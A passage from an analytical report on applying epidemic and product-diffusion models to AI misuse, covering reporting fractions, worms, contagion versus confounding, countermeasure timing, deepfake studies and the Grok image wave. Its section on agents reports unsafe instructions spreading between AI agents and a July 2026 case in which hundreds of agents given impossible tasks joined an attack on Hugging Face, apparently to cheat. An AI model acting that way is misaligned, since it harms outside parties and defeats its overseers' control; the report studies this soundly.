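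Court decisions provide another test of the method. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares three counts, taken in early June 2026, of US decisions about invented citations. Charlotin had 1,058. The legal research services Lexis and Westlaw, which attach warnings to such decisions, had 889 and 797. Nobody has published the overlap here either, but if Lexis and Westlaw shared more than 670 decisions, the formula would give a total below the 1,058 that Charlotin had already found. They probably do share more than that, since both collect published decisions from the same courts. Even a correct estimate would count only the decisions, because an invented citation that no judge noticed can't appear on any of the three lists.

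The estimate can also be too high. If one database covers mainly the English-language press and the other mainly Kosovo, they will share few cases even if both are thorough. Missed matches have the same effect. If an analyst fails to recognise 20 of the 100 shared cases because the two databases describe them differently, m falls to 80 and the estimated total rises from 300 to 375.

Adding a third news database wouldn't help much. With three lists, statisticians can allow for some dependence between pairs, but they still have to make an assumption about the cases missing from all three. Pairing a news database with a list that collects cases in a different way, such as a bank's fraud log, would be more useful. The two lists must use the same definition and contain enough detail to match individual cases. California's crash reports and AIID did not meet these requirements.

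### Putting f into an epidemic model

An outside estimate of f fills the gap that early reports leave in an epidemic model. Liu, Magal and Webb's method needs it to work out how many people are infectious at the start. If countermeasures stop the wave while most people are still susceptible, the last step is simply

total cases = projected recorded cases / f

If the estimate of f is twice the true value, the estimated total will be half the true total. The estimate of f must also come from the right period. Li and colleagues estimated that 14% of infections in China were reported before the travel restrictions and 65% in the days afterwards. The wave's 63,242 reported cases represent about 452,000 infections if f is 14%, but about 97,000 if it is 65%.

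When the count and f are both uncertain, their errors combine. If the errors are independent, the rule on a logarithmic scale is

(error in total)² = (error in count)² + (error in f)²

Nowcasting raised the eight voice-cloning entries to an estimated 14, with a range of 9 to 21. If bank records suggest that f is 1%, give or take a factor of two, the central estimate is about 1,400 victims, with a range of roughly 600 to 3,100. Nearly all of that width comes from f, so a better delay curve would hardly narrow it. The range covers only cases that have already happened, and a projection of the final total would add uncertainty about countermeasures.

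If a wave instead ends because it runs out of susceptible people, f affects the estimate of how many cases are still to come, but not the estimate of the final total. Suppose 10,000 people might take up a misuse technique and R0 is known to be 1.5, so about 5,800 of them will eventually use it. If 80 users are on record so far, an f of 5% means 1,600 users to date, with 4,200 still to come. An f of 2.5% means 3,200 users to date, which puts the wave almost exactly at its peak, with 2,600 to come. An f of 1% would mean 8,000 users to date, which is more than the final total of 5,800, so one of the inputs must be wrong.

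That example requires the reporting fraction for users of the technique, but surveys and complaints measure it for victims, and the two can be very different. Suppose each scammer has 100 victims and each victim has a 1% chance of being on record, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of a scammer's victims is on record is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If investigators could link the recorded victims to scammers, they would know of most of the scammers. A forecaster who divided the number of known scammers by the victims' 1% would overestimate the total by a factor of 63.

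## Whether misuse techniques spread like infections

Knowing what share of scammers is on record is useful in an epidemic model only if a scamming technique spreads like an infection, which requires four conditions. People who use the technique must lead others to take it up. There must be a definable group of people who might do so. Users must eventually stop using the technique, or at least stop passing it on. And the pattern of who learns from whom must be stable enough that last month's growth helps predict next month's.

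| Compartment | For a technique such as voice cloning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | people who would use it if they knew how and could get the tool | every cheaper or easier tool adds more of them |
| Infectious | people who use it and show others | many users keep it to themselves, and some teachers never use it |
| Reported or unreported | users whom the authorities do or don't know about | records mostly describe victims |
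| Removed | people who gave up, or whom the police or a company stopped | a banned user can open a new account |

No published study appears to have tested these premises on people who misuse AI. The evidence comes from things that are easier to observe, and the strongest support for the analogy comes from computer worms.

### Worms and cyber-insurance

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) describe a worm that infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001. All four premises roughly held. Infected machines tried to infect others, and the population at risk was computers running an unpatched version of Microsoft's web server, according to the internet research centre CAIDA. A machine left that population when its owner patched it. The worm also chose its targets at random, which matches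 the simplest epidemic model's assumption about contacts.

If infected machines stay infected, the model shrinks to one equation, where I is the number infected and N the number at risk:

dI/dt = β I (1 − I/N)

New infections peak at βN/4, when half the machines are infected. CAIDA puts the peak at more than 2,000 a minute, so with N = 359,000, β is at least 1.3 an hour and infections double about every half hour at the start. Under the equation, infections starting from a single machine reach half the population in 9.6 hours and 99% in another 3.4. That total of 13 hours is close to what happened. But both inputs were obtained after the outbreak, so the match doesn't show that anyone could have forecast it.

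Modeling the worm's longer history took more than one equation. In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley added countermeasures by users and internet providers, and the congestion the worm itself caused, which slowed its spread. In *E-UDE*, Kumar, Ghosh and Kumar (2026) used compartments for defensive response and congestion, a term for attacks from outside, and a neural network to account for what the equations missed. Their error was about 66% lower than that of a single-equation growth model. When they trained the model on the first quarter of the data, its output closely matched the rest. However, they say they built the outside-attack signal from the same scan record that the model has to reproduce, so I wouldn't count this as a successful forecast.

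The Code Red worm was due to start spreading again on 1 August. The day before, a contributor to a network operators' mailing list expected it to infect 100,000 to 300,000 machines within hours (*Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*). The forecast relied on a survey of how quickly owners were patching their machines. Such surveys let researchers measure the susceptible population directly, which nobody can do for voice-cloning scammers.

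Insurers use compartmental models for similar attacks. In a 2021 model by Hillairet and Lopez, an epidemic like the WannaCry ransomware outbreak spreads among firms worldwide. Its course determines the risk that each of an insurer's customers is infected at any moment. As *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) explains, those customers are only a tiny part of the worldwide population, so what happens to them has little effect on the epidemic. If the attack reaches 5% of all firms, an insurer with 1,000 typical customers should expect about 50 claims.

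An insurer can also work backwards from claims to estimate the share of firms hit, because it knows how many customers it has. For example, 50 claims from 1,000 customers suggest that about 5% of similar firms were hit. The same estimate isn't possible from an AI incident database, because nobody knows how many organizations could have reported to it.

Contagion is only one way to model cyber claims. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) adopts Hillairet and Lopez's approach for a single outbreak, but also describes earlier models in which attacks arrive independently, and others in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. The choice matters less for worms, because their code shows how they spread, and each hacked machine is also a carrier. Voice-cloning scams don't spread from victim to victim in this way, since people who lose money to them don't start cloning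 voices themselves.

### Fitting people into compartments

The susceptible population for a misuse technique can change within a day. Suppose 200,000 people have the motive to use a technique, but only 10,000 of them have the skill. If a company releases an app that removes the need for skill, the susceptible population grows twentyfold without anyone recruiting new users. An epidemic model with a fixed susceptible population could fit the extra users only with a higher transmission rate.

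People also leave the active state less cleanly than patients do. A company may ban a scammer's account, but the scammer can return with another one. If everyone who stops becomes susceptible again, the wave settles at a steady level where this share of the population is active at any time:

active share = 1 − 1/R0

For R0 = 1.5, the active share settles at a third of the population and incidents keep accumulating, whereas under the final-size relation the outbreak ends after reaching 58% of people. Kumar and colleagues also allow for reinfection in computers, since a machine that its owner cleans but doesn't patch can catch the worm again.

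The comparison with infections may be weakest on contact patterns. One person can show a technique to a friend or post a video that a million people watch. Suppose one user in 100 publishes a guide that recruits 150 others, and the remaining 99 recruit nobody. Each user then recruits an average of 1.5 others. But if ten people start using the technique, there is a 90% chance that none of them publishes a guide and the spread stops immediately. In the other 10% of cases, they recruit at least 150 people. A smooth curve fitted to early counts would predict neither outcome.

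Several routes that are weak individually can also cause an epidemic together. The Conficker worm of 2008 spread within local networks, to neighbouring networks and across the whole internet. Zhang, Zhou and Chain (2014), in *Hybrid Epidemics*, estimated the worm's parameters from the first day of data and found that none of the three routes alone would have caused a successful epidemic. A misuse technique might spread through forums, private chats and videos. If each user led to an average of 0.5 new users through each route, R0 would be 1.5. Closing any one route would reduce it to 1, but early counts wouldn't show which routes mattered.

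### Imitation and broadcast

Even if a technique gains users along a curve like Code Red's, the users may not be recruiting each other. They may all have read the same article. Marketing researchers have studied this problem since Frank Bass's *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which modelled first purchases of eleven household products. Bass's equation is

dA/dt = (p + qA/M)(M − A)

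where A is the number of people who have adopted a product so far and M is the number who ever will. The coefficient p measures outside influence, such as advertising, and q measures the influence of earlier adopters. If p is zero, the equation is the same as the one for Code Red. If q is zero, nobody imitates anybody, and with constant advertising the number of new adopters is highest on the first day and then falls.

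Most products spread through both outside influence and imitation. The course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* give averages between 0.0007 and 0.03 for p and between 0.38 and 0.53 for q. Imitation overtakes outside influence once qA/M exceeds p. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, that happens when 2.5% of eventual adopters have bought the product. Before then, most new buyers come from advertising, although imitation drives most later sales. The first few cases of a misuse technique may therefore come from the period when imitation matters least.

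The Bass model also undermines the method that Liu and colleagues used to find hidden infections. While A is small compared with M, the solution is approximately

A(t) = [pM/(q − p)] × [exp((q − p)t) − 1]

This has the same form as the curve they fitted to early COVID-19 reports. They took China's first 200 daily reports as a sign of about 1,670 hidden infections. Fitting a Bass model to the same curve would imply that there were no earlier cases and that some outside influence was bringing in 200 recorded cases a day. We know that the first interpretation is right for a virus, but a forecaster would have to find out which is right for a scam technique.

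Even if the Bass model is right, the early curve determines only pM and q − p, not M itself. M is the final total in this model, because all M potential adopters eventually adopt. If p is small compared with q, doubling M and halving p would change the early curve very little.

Outside influence can resemble contagion even more closely if it grows. Suppose a company rolls out a new tool to 1,000 customers in the first week, 2,000 more in the second, 4,000 more in the third and 8,000 more in the fourth, and 1% of each group misuse it immediately. The number of new misusers each week is 10, 20, 40 and 80. The numbers would be the same if ten people started using a technique and each new user taught it to two others a week later. But if the rollout ends after the fourth week, there are no new misusers in week five, whereas the taught technique gains 160. Stopping the first ten users before they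 could teach anyone would also have prevented the 140 cases in weeks two to four if the technique was taught, but none of them if the rollout was the cause.

Marketing can be mistaken for contagion. *Medical Innovation*, a study by Coleman, Katz and Menzel, described the spread of the antibiotic tetracycline among doctors as social contagion. Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalysed the data in *Medical Innovation Revisited* (2001), adding figures on how heavily drug companies had advertised. Once they controlled for marketing, the contagion effect disappeared. A later reanalysis found that the doctors' social network did contribute to the spread. Even this partial answer took decades and required data on individual doctors.

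### Why more data may not separate the two

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with two friends, Joey and Ian, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have jumped first and inspired Ian. They may instead have become friends because both love thrills, in which case each might have jumped anyway. Or the bridge may have been falling down, so that jumping was the safest thing for both of them to do.

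Friendship based on a shared trait is called homophily. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if the trait is unobserved, data on who knows whom and who did what are not in general enough to distinguish homophily from contagion. Suppose Ian and Joey are friends. Joey's past behaviour is evidence about his own hidden traits and, because friends tend to be alike, about Ian's, which affect what Ian does next. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's future behaviour even if neither influences the other. Controlling for Ian's own past behaviour doesn't remove the problem, and neither does adding a third friend.

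For AI misuse, Ian and Joey could be two members of a fraud forum who start cloning voices a week apart. They joined the forum because both were already fraudsters, and both may have noticed the same new app. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls the effect of such shared surroundings on people who know each other environmental confounding. According to Shalizi and Thomas, estimating contagion requires measuring the traits that drive either the behaviour or the friendship, or making strong assumptions about how they work. Criminal investigations might supply some of this information, for example from messages in which one offender teaches another.

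The dispute over mass shootings in the United States shows how hard the problem is even with good records of events. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, used a self-exciting model, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another:

expected events today = background rate + the fading effects of all past events

They fitted this to 176 mass killings with firearms between 2006 and 2013. Each killing appeared to incite 0.30 more (interval 0.12 to 0.56), with the effect lasting 13 days on average. For smaller shootings, in which at most three people died, they found no significant contagion and suggested that such events may be less sensational. But the estimate for smaller shootings was almost the same, 0.28, with a wider interval, so the data can't show that they are less contagious.

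Two later studies failed to reproduce the result. One of them, King and Jacobson's *Random Acts of Violence?*, examined 323 mass killings and found them spread evenly over time, with no sign that one made another more likely. According to Diouane and Silver's *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (2026), Towers replied that the difference came from grouping events into time bins instead of using exact dates. Fox and colleagues studied news coverage directly and found that shootings increase coverage but that coverage has little short-term effect on shootings. Hornberger, King and Jacobson's later *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion* (2025) found at most a subtle effect.

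Diouane and Silver's results suggest how a changing background rate can be mistaken for contagion. They asked whether shootings in which the attacker survives lead to others in which the attacker dies, and assumed a constant background rate. From 1966 to 2024, each shooting that the attacker survived appeared to trigger an average of 0.34 shootings in which the attacker died. When they split the data at 2000, the estimates were 0.10 for the earlier period and 0.25 for the later one, both below the full-period estimate. The intervals are wide, but one would expect this pattern if the full-period fit had attributed some of the long-run change in the background rate to contagion. The release of an AI tool would change the background rate much faster.

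Even if Towers and colleagues are right, their estimate of 0.30 is far below 1. Each unprompted killing would lead to about 1.4 killings in total, including itself (1 / (1 − 0.30)). Contagion of this kind amplifies a harm that continues for other reasons. The eventual total depends mainly on the background rate, so an outbreak model that leaves out that rate would be unsuitable.

The model can also miss imitation that takes years. Diouane and Silver cite a study of copycat attackers in which nearly 80% struck more than a year after their role model, with an average gap of about eight years. Someone could likewise find a guide to an AI misuse technique long after its author had stopped using the technique.

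### When a reported case keeps recruiting

In Liu and colleagues' model, the authorities isolate every reported case, so reporting slows the epidemic. Publicity about a misuse technique may do the opposite by telling potential users that it works. To allow for this, let κ be the rate at which a reported case recruits others, compared with an unreported one. Their formula for R0 becomes

R0 = τS [1/ν + (1 − f + κf)/η]

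where τS is the number of people one user recruits per day at the start. The table uses invented figures, with 0.1 recruits a day over an average of 5 days before a case can come to light and 6 days after.

| Reporting fraction f | κ = 0 (reported users are isolated) | κ = 1 (reporting has no effect) | κ = 3 (publicity recruits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 60% | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.82 |
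| 90% | 0.56 | 1.10 | 2.18 |

If reported cases are isolated, better reporting turns a slowly growing wave into one that dies out, but if publicity leads more people to try the technique, better reporting makes the wave grow faster. Reports would then rise both because news coverage causes more cases and because it increases the share that gets reported.

The clearest evidence that publicity can spread a harm comes from suicide. *When severe violence becomes a script* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which suicides rose by about 13% in the one to two months after reports of a celebrity's suicide. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* represents the effect in a compartmental model where the memory of people who have died continues to influence the living, whereas an ordinary epidemic model would count the dead as removed. To match the rise in deaths after Robin Williams's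 suicide in 2014, the fitted rate of contagion among people already considering suicide had to triple.

Fraud has different motives, and the closest evidence is the criminologist Ray Surette's work on copycat crime. As Mohiyeddini summarises it, offenders take instructions from the media more than motives, and copying is more common in property crime than in expressive violence. A minority of prisoners say they have tried a crime they saw depicted. It is therefore plausible that people already inclined to fraud try a scam after reading a detailed news story about it. But some of them would be switching from older scams, so voice-cloning cases could rise steeply while the total number of fraud victims barely changed.

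Publicity also warns potential victims. After Code Red resumed in August 2001, a contributor to *Code Red growth stats* doubted that it would reach July's level, because many owners had patched their machines and the news coverage had "some effect". A story about voice cloning might lead a family to agree on a password. Whether coverage does more to recruit scammers than to protect victims probably depends on how much practical detail it gives. There appears to be no published estimate of κ for AI misuse.

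### Harmful instructions passing between AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, often reading messages and files that other agents have written. They may fit an epidemic model better than human misusers do. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, define the compartments for an agent's working session. A susceptible session has met no unsafe instructions, an exposed one has received them, and an infected one acts on them or passes them on. A recovered session has gone back to normal, or someone has reset it, but it can be infected again. In the simplest case

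R0 = d × q

where d is the number of other sessions that receive the instructions from an infected one, and q is the chance that each of them adopts them.

Wu and colleagues tested agents in 20 simulated scenarios. The agents did something harmful in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, depending on the model, but in 40% to 95% of cases when they inherited another agent's unsafe work in progress. If q were between 40% and 95%, an infected session would need to reach only 1.1 to 2.5 others (d) for R0 to exceed 1. Wu and colleagues warn against estimating R0 from these results because they supplied the unsafe work themselves and nobody has measured d in a real system. They did not observe a chain of infections.

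*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) observed chains of infection in simulated groups of 30 agents. Early infected agents each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others, and that number fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out, as in an epidemic. A few agents caused most of the infections. But the total grew in a nearly straight line, by about one agent every two time steps, because agents met too rarely for exponential growth. An exponential curve fitted to the first few cases would have badly overestimated how many came next.

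*Mind Viruses* (2026) sets out to test whether, in longer chains, an idea that one agent passes on successfully becomes less contagious with each retelling. Suppose the first agent infects two others, and the average number of new infections per agent then falls by a quarter with each generation, to 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8. The outbreak ends after about 15 infections, though its first two generations look like the start of a much larger one.

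The largest known real case shows both contagion and a shared cause. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a shared message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. The first message drew more than 50 agents within a few hours.

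Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, so they had the same reason to look for a way to cheat, even though their activity could look like an epidemic on a graph. Numbers also jumped when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and activity fell after many runs ended. A model fitted to the early growth could not have accounted for the launch schedule. Old messages also stayed on the board for new agents to read, so an agent could recruit others after its own run ended.

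Wijk and colleagues could resolve some of this because they had the agents' transcripts, which showed when each agent first read the board and when it first took part in the attack. That is close to the record of transmission needed to solve Shalizi and Thomas's problem, although agents with the same impossible task might have found some of the same ideas independently.

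## How the timing of countermeasures changes the total

If a misuse technique spreads from user to user, each day of delay makes a countermeasure less effective, because the number of people passing the technique on keeps growing. Epidemic models can estimate the effect of a delay with less information than a forecast of the total requires.

### What a week's delay costs

Early in a wave, so few people have been affected that the number of susceptible people hardly changes. In the model of Liu and colleagues, doubling the number of infectious people on the day a countermeasure starts then doubles every later count as well. Over d days, a wave that grows at a rate r multiplies its infectious people by exp(rd). If the same countermeasure starts d days later, then

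new total ≈ old total × exp(r d)

At China's growth rate of 0.25 a day, delaying countermeasures by a week multiplies the total by exp(0.25 × 7), or 5.8. In the fitted model, China's countermeasures start on 27 January 2020 and the final total is about 62,000 reported cases. Starting on 3 February would have led to about 360,000, and starting on 20 January to about 11,000.

The formula does not include the reporting fraction f, so a forecaster who doesn't know how many cases a wave will cause can still estimate that a week's delay would multiply that number by six. But the formula uses the growth rate of cases, and the growth rate of reports matches it only while f stays constant.

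Other models give similar results. A review, *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, cites a Chinese model with 40,991 cases if measures had come five days earlier and 351,874 if they had come five days later. The total grows by a factor of 8.6 over those ten days, an exponential growth rate of about 0.21 a day. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* (Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues, 2020) estimated growth of 28% a day in Germany. Five days of growth at that rate multiplies cases by 1.28^5, or 3.4, and in the paper's simulations a five-day delay changed the total more than threefold.

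The formula fails once a wave has reached a large share of the people it can reach. Suppose 10,000 people might take up a misuse technique, and a countermeasure applied without delay would hold the total to 500. With a growth rate of 0.25 a day, the formula gives 2,900 users after a one-week delay and 16,600 after a two-week delay, which is more than the 10,000 who might take it up.

England's first lockdown shows why the choice of growth rate matters. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* puts deaths in the first wave at 48,600. It estimates 25,600 deaths if the lockdown had started a week earlier and 132,800 if it had started a week later, so a week's delay multiplies deaths by 1.9 in the first case and 2.7 in the second. Liu and colleagues' early growth rate for the United Kingdom, 0.17 a day, would multiply them by 3.3. The difference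 is plausible because growth had probably slowed before the lockdown of 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says the government issued advisory restrictions on 16 March. It also concludes that an earlier lockdown would have prevented about 23,000 deaths.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* instead shifted the start of both the voluntary measures and the lockdown. Starting both one week earlier would have cut confirmed cases by 74%, and starting both two weeks earlier would have cut them by 93%. These are reductions by factors of about 3.8 and 14. Since 3.8 × 3.8 is about 14, each week divides cases by about the same factor, as the formula predicts.

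### Slow and gradual measures

In the model, cases keep rising for ln(R0) / µ days after a countermeasure starts, where µ is the strength of the measure. This is about ten days in the fit for China. China had 4,515 reported cases on 27 January and 63,242 in the end, so 93% of the total came after the countermeasures had begun.

Stronger measures shorten this period. With µ = 0.2 instead of 0.1, the four equations give about 28,000 reported cases instead of 62,000. Starting the weaker measures three days earlier would have the same effect. If the stronger measures took an extra week to prepare, the total would be about 160,000, so the weaker ones would be the better choice.

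Governments often act in steps, which makes it hard to say when the countermeasure started. Dehning and colleagues modeled the transmission rate in Germany as changing up to three times and estimated the dates of the changes from case reports. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the delay formula to their growth rates.

| Step | Estimated date | Growth per day before | Growth per day after | Effect on the total if this step and all later ones come a week late |
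|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling large events | 7 March | 0.30 | 0.12 | × 8.2 |
| Closing schools and many shops | 16 March | 0.12 | 0.02 | × 2.3 |
| Banning most contact | 24 March | 0.02 | −0.03 | × 1.2 |

Only the last step made new infections fall, but a delay to the first would have cost far more.

The reports were not enough to date these changes precisely. If people take two weeks to change their behaviour, the total is about the same as if everyone had changed on the middle day. A slow change that starts early therefore looks much like a fast change that starts late. A version of the model with only two changes fitted the German data almost as well as the version with three, because its second change was longer and covered part of the third. Each change also took about two weeks to show up in the case counts.

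Uncertainty about when countermeasures start can make a forecast of the total very inaccurate. Liu and colleagues considered any start date from 22 February to 10 March reasonable for Italy. At Italy's growth rate of 0.18 a day, those 17 days change the forecast total by a factor of 21 if the strength of the measures is fixed.

### Patches, paywalls, bans and laws

Most measures against AI misuse reach only some users, unlike a national lockdown, which applies to everyone in the country. When a company patches a model on its own servers, all its customers lose the old version at once, but people who have downloaded an open model keep their copies. A paywall deters people who won't pay or don't want to give their name. An account ban works until the user opens another account, and a law mainly deters people who expect the authorities to enforce it. Partial limits may leave much of the harm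 in place. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) found that Grok was still making sexualised pictures of real people in February and March 2026, after X had restricted the feature.

Users may also move elsewhere. If a measure reaches a share c of users, and a share m of those switch to another tool and recruit as before, the reproduction number becomes

R = R0 × [1 − c(1 − m)]

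Suppose R0 is 1.5 and a ban reaches 60% of users. If none of them switch, R falls to 0.6 and the wave dies out. If half of them switch, R is 1.05 and the wave keeps growing slowly. The ban would still be worthwhile, because under the final-size relation a wave with an R of 1.05 reaches about 9% of potential users, compared with 58% for an R of 1.5. But a forecaster who assumed the ban had stopped the wave would badly underestimate the total.

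### Did anything reduce deepfake incidents?

Abraham and colleagues looked for the effects of real countermeasures in 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated March 2017 to September 2025. They used the same pipeline as for self-driving cars. Because nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, they substituted for exposure the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs. Each star lost half its weight every 24 months.

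A regression predicted the number of incidents each month from the stars, Google searches for "deepfake" and a time trend. Each month's risk score is the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted counts, measured in standard deviations from the long-run average.

Abraham and colleagues found that risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed above average for the remaining 43 months. They compared the three months before and after each of 22 laws, company policies and other measures. Risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. It did not change significantly after the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement by governments on AI safety, or after the EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024. The researchers conclude that measures work when they reach a chokepoint such as a platform, and fail when anonymous users already have the software.

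That conclusion is plausible, but the TikTok result is weak evidence for it. In 2020 the database recorded a deepfake incident only every three to five months, so the six months around the policy change probably contain one or two. The same test shows a rise of 1.77 standard deviations after December 2019, when Facebook launched a contest to build deepfake detectors. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the contest led to more adversarial discovery. But with so few cases, a swing this large could come from a single incident falling in one quarter instead of the next.

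Abraham and colleagues say the break in March 2022 coincided with the mainstream release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but neither program appears to have been public by then. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates Roop's GitHub repository to 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion's to 17 August 2023. *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025), a survey of deepfake tools, lists release dates within a month of these. The two programs came out 14 and 17 months after the jump they are supposed to explain. In their appendix, Abraham and colleagues themselves credit Roop with a "2023 viral explosion".

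The date of the break also depends on the settings. When Abraham and colleagues varied how fast stars lose their weight, the main break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. Dividing the series more finely places the rise in January 2023, which is closer to the surge in the raw counts but still several months before Roop.

The 43 raised months were not uniformly high. They form one long segment that averages 0.43 standard deviations above the mean, but a separate analysis that groups similar months together places 13 of them in the low-risk groups. The finer division puts the last eight months almost exactly at the long-run average, although they had 13.2 incidents a month, the most in the series. Their score is low because the programs had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether risk per user fell or stars grew faster than actual use.

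The raw record shows a lasting increase in deepfake incidents, from about 15 in the five years before March 2022 to 6.5 a month afterwards. Some of that increase could come from greater media interest. The record is also of little use for forecasting, since three standard methods fitted to the same series projected 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

### Three forums after a new law

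Counting posts on the forums where people share deepfakes gives a measure that doesn't depend on which incidents the news covers. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, did this for three sites around two events in spring 2025. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, shut down after losing a service provider.

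For each deepfake section, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the same site's other pornography sections that had followed a similar path before the vote. The estimated effect is the gap that opened between the section and its control after the vote. They then repeated the calculation for the other sections, as if the events had targeted those instead. A rank of 1 means that the deepfake section diverged from its control more than any other section did, relative to how well each had matched its control before.

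| Site and section | Extra posts per week | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | 17 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | 1 of 10 |

(Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro withhold the names of two sites so as not to send them visitors.)

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the requests section of 4chan, an anonymous forum, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes. Most seemed to be about private individuals, often girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

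This is good evidence that the two events did not cause a large drop on these sites by the end of September 2025, but much weaker evidence that they caused the increase. Posts on Website A began to rise relative to the control in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote and around a British deadline for sites to assess their illegal content. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so its traffic was still recovering when the bill passed. The comparison sections mostly contain ordinary pornography, which gains less from better image generators. If the tools improved that spring, deepfake posts could have grown faster than the comparison posts without any new law.

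Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret the increase mainly as displacement from one site to another, but they did not follow individual users between sites. Displacement seems to explain only part of the increase. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, which had been running for about seven years when it closed. That is an average of roughly 130 posts a week, while Website A alone gained 737. Former MrDeepfakes users could account for most of that gain only if they were posting far more than the site's earlier average.

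Displacement has happened before. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018. In the same year, two large sex-advertising sites closed after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking, and advertising on offshore sites grew within months. A forecaster who tracked only the closed sites would have wrongly concluded that the wave had ended.

### When a measure changes the reports

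Forum posts can be counted whether or not a victim complains, but most records of AI harm depend on someone reporting it. A countermeasure can change how often people report harm. The monthly figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | Cases | f | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the measure | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| The measure works, and victims get an easy way to complain | 500 | 10% | 50 |
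| Users move to private chats | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |

The measure that halves the harm appears to have no effect, while the one that only hides harm appears to reduce it by 60%. Liu and colleagues' model would produce the same error because it holds f constant.

Complaint channels can also misclassify cases. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of X in which complaints about non-consensual sexual pictures led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright claims got pictures taken down quickly. A victim who knows this has good reason to file a copyright claim, and X may then record a copyright dispute instead of abuse. If the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes ordinary complaints effective, recorded abuse could rise sharply even as the number of victims falls.

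A company could avoid this problem by checking a random sample of its model's outputs before and after a change, because the result would not depend on who complains. But the company would have to start sampling before the change, and the sample would miss users who had moved to another company's model.

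## A worked case: the Grok image wave of December 2025 and January 2026

Researchers were able to sample the outputs of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, before and after it was restricted. Grok posts images publicly on the social network X, so outsiders could count them during the wave. The first estimate, extended over the whole wave, comes to about 16,000 sexualised images, while one of the last estimates is 3 million.

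### From an editing feature to a paywall

X users can call on Grok in a public reply, and its answer appears in the same thread. xAI gave Grok the ability to edit photos in December 2025. Artists were complaining on 24 December that nobody could opt out, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Security Lapse Leads to Generation of Child Abuse Material*.

Accounts differ on when the sexual use took off. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that such requests grew throughout December. *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025), from Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI images, puts the start a few days before New Year. Some adult-content creators used Grok to sexualise pictures of themselves for marketing, and other users almost immediately did the same to pictures of women who had not agreed.

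On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), used data from an analytics company to count all the images Grok posted, sexual or not. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. The daily average rose by a factor of 14, from about 35,000 to about 490,000.

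French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. The next day Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, but the feature stayed open to everyone. On 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January it said the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Neither limit applied to Grok's separate app and website.

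### Five attempts at a count

Copyleaks made its estimate on 31 December by browsing the public photo tab of Grok's account. Its reviewers counted sexualized edits of images that seemed to show a real woman, with no clear sign that she had consented, and found roughly one a minute.

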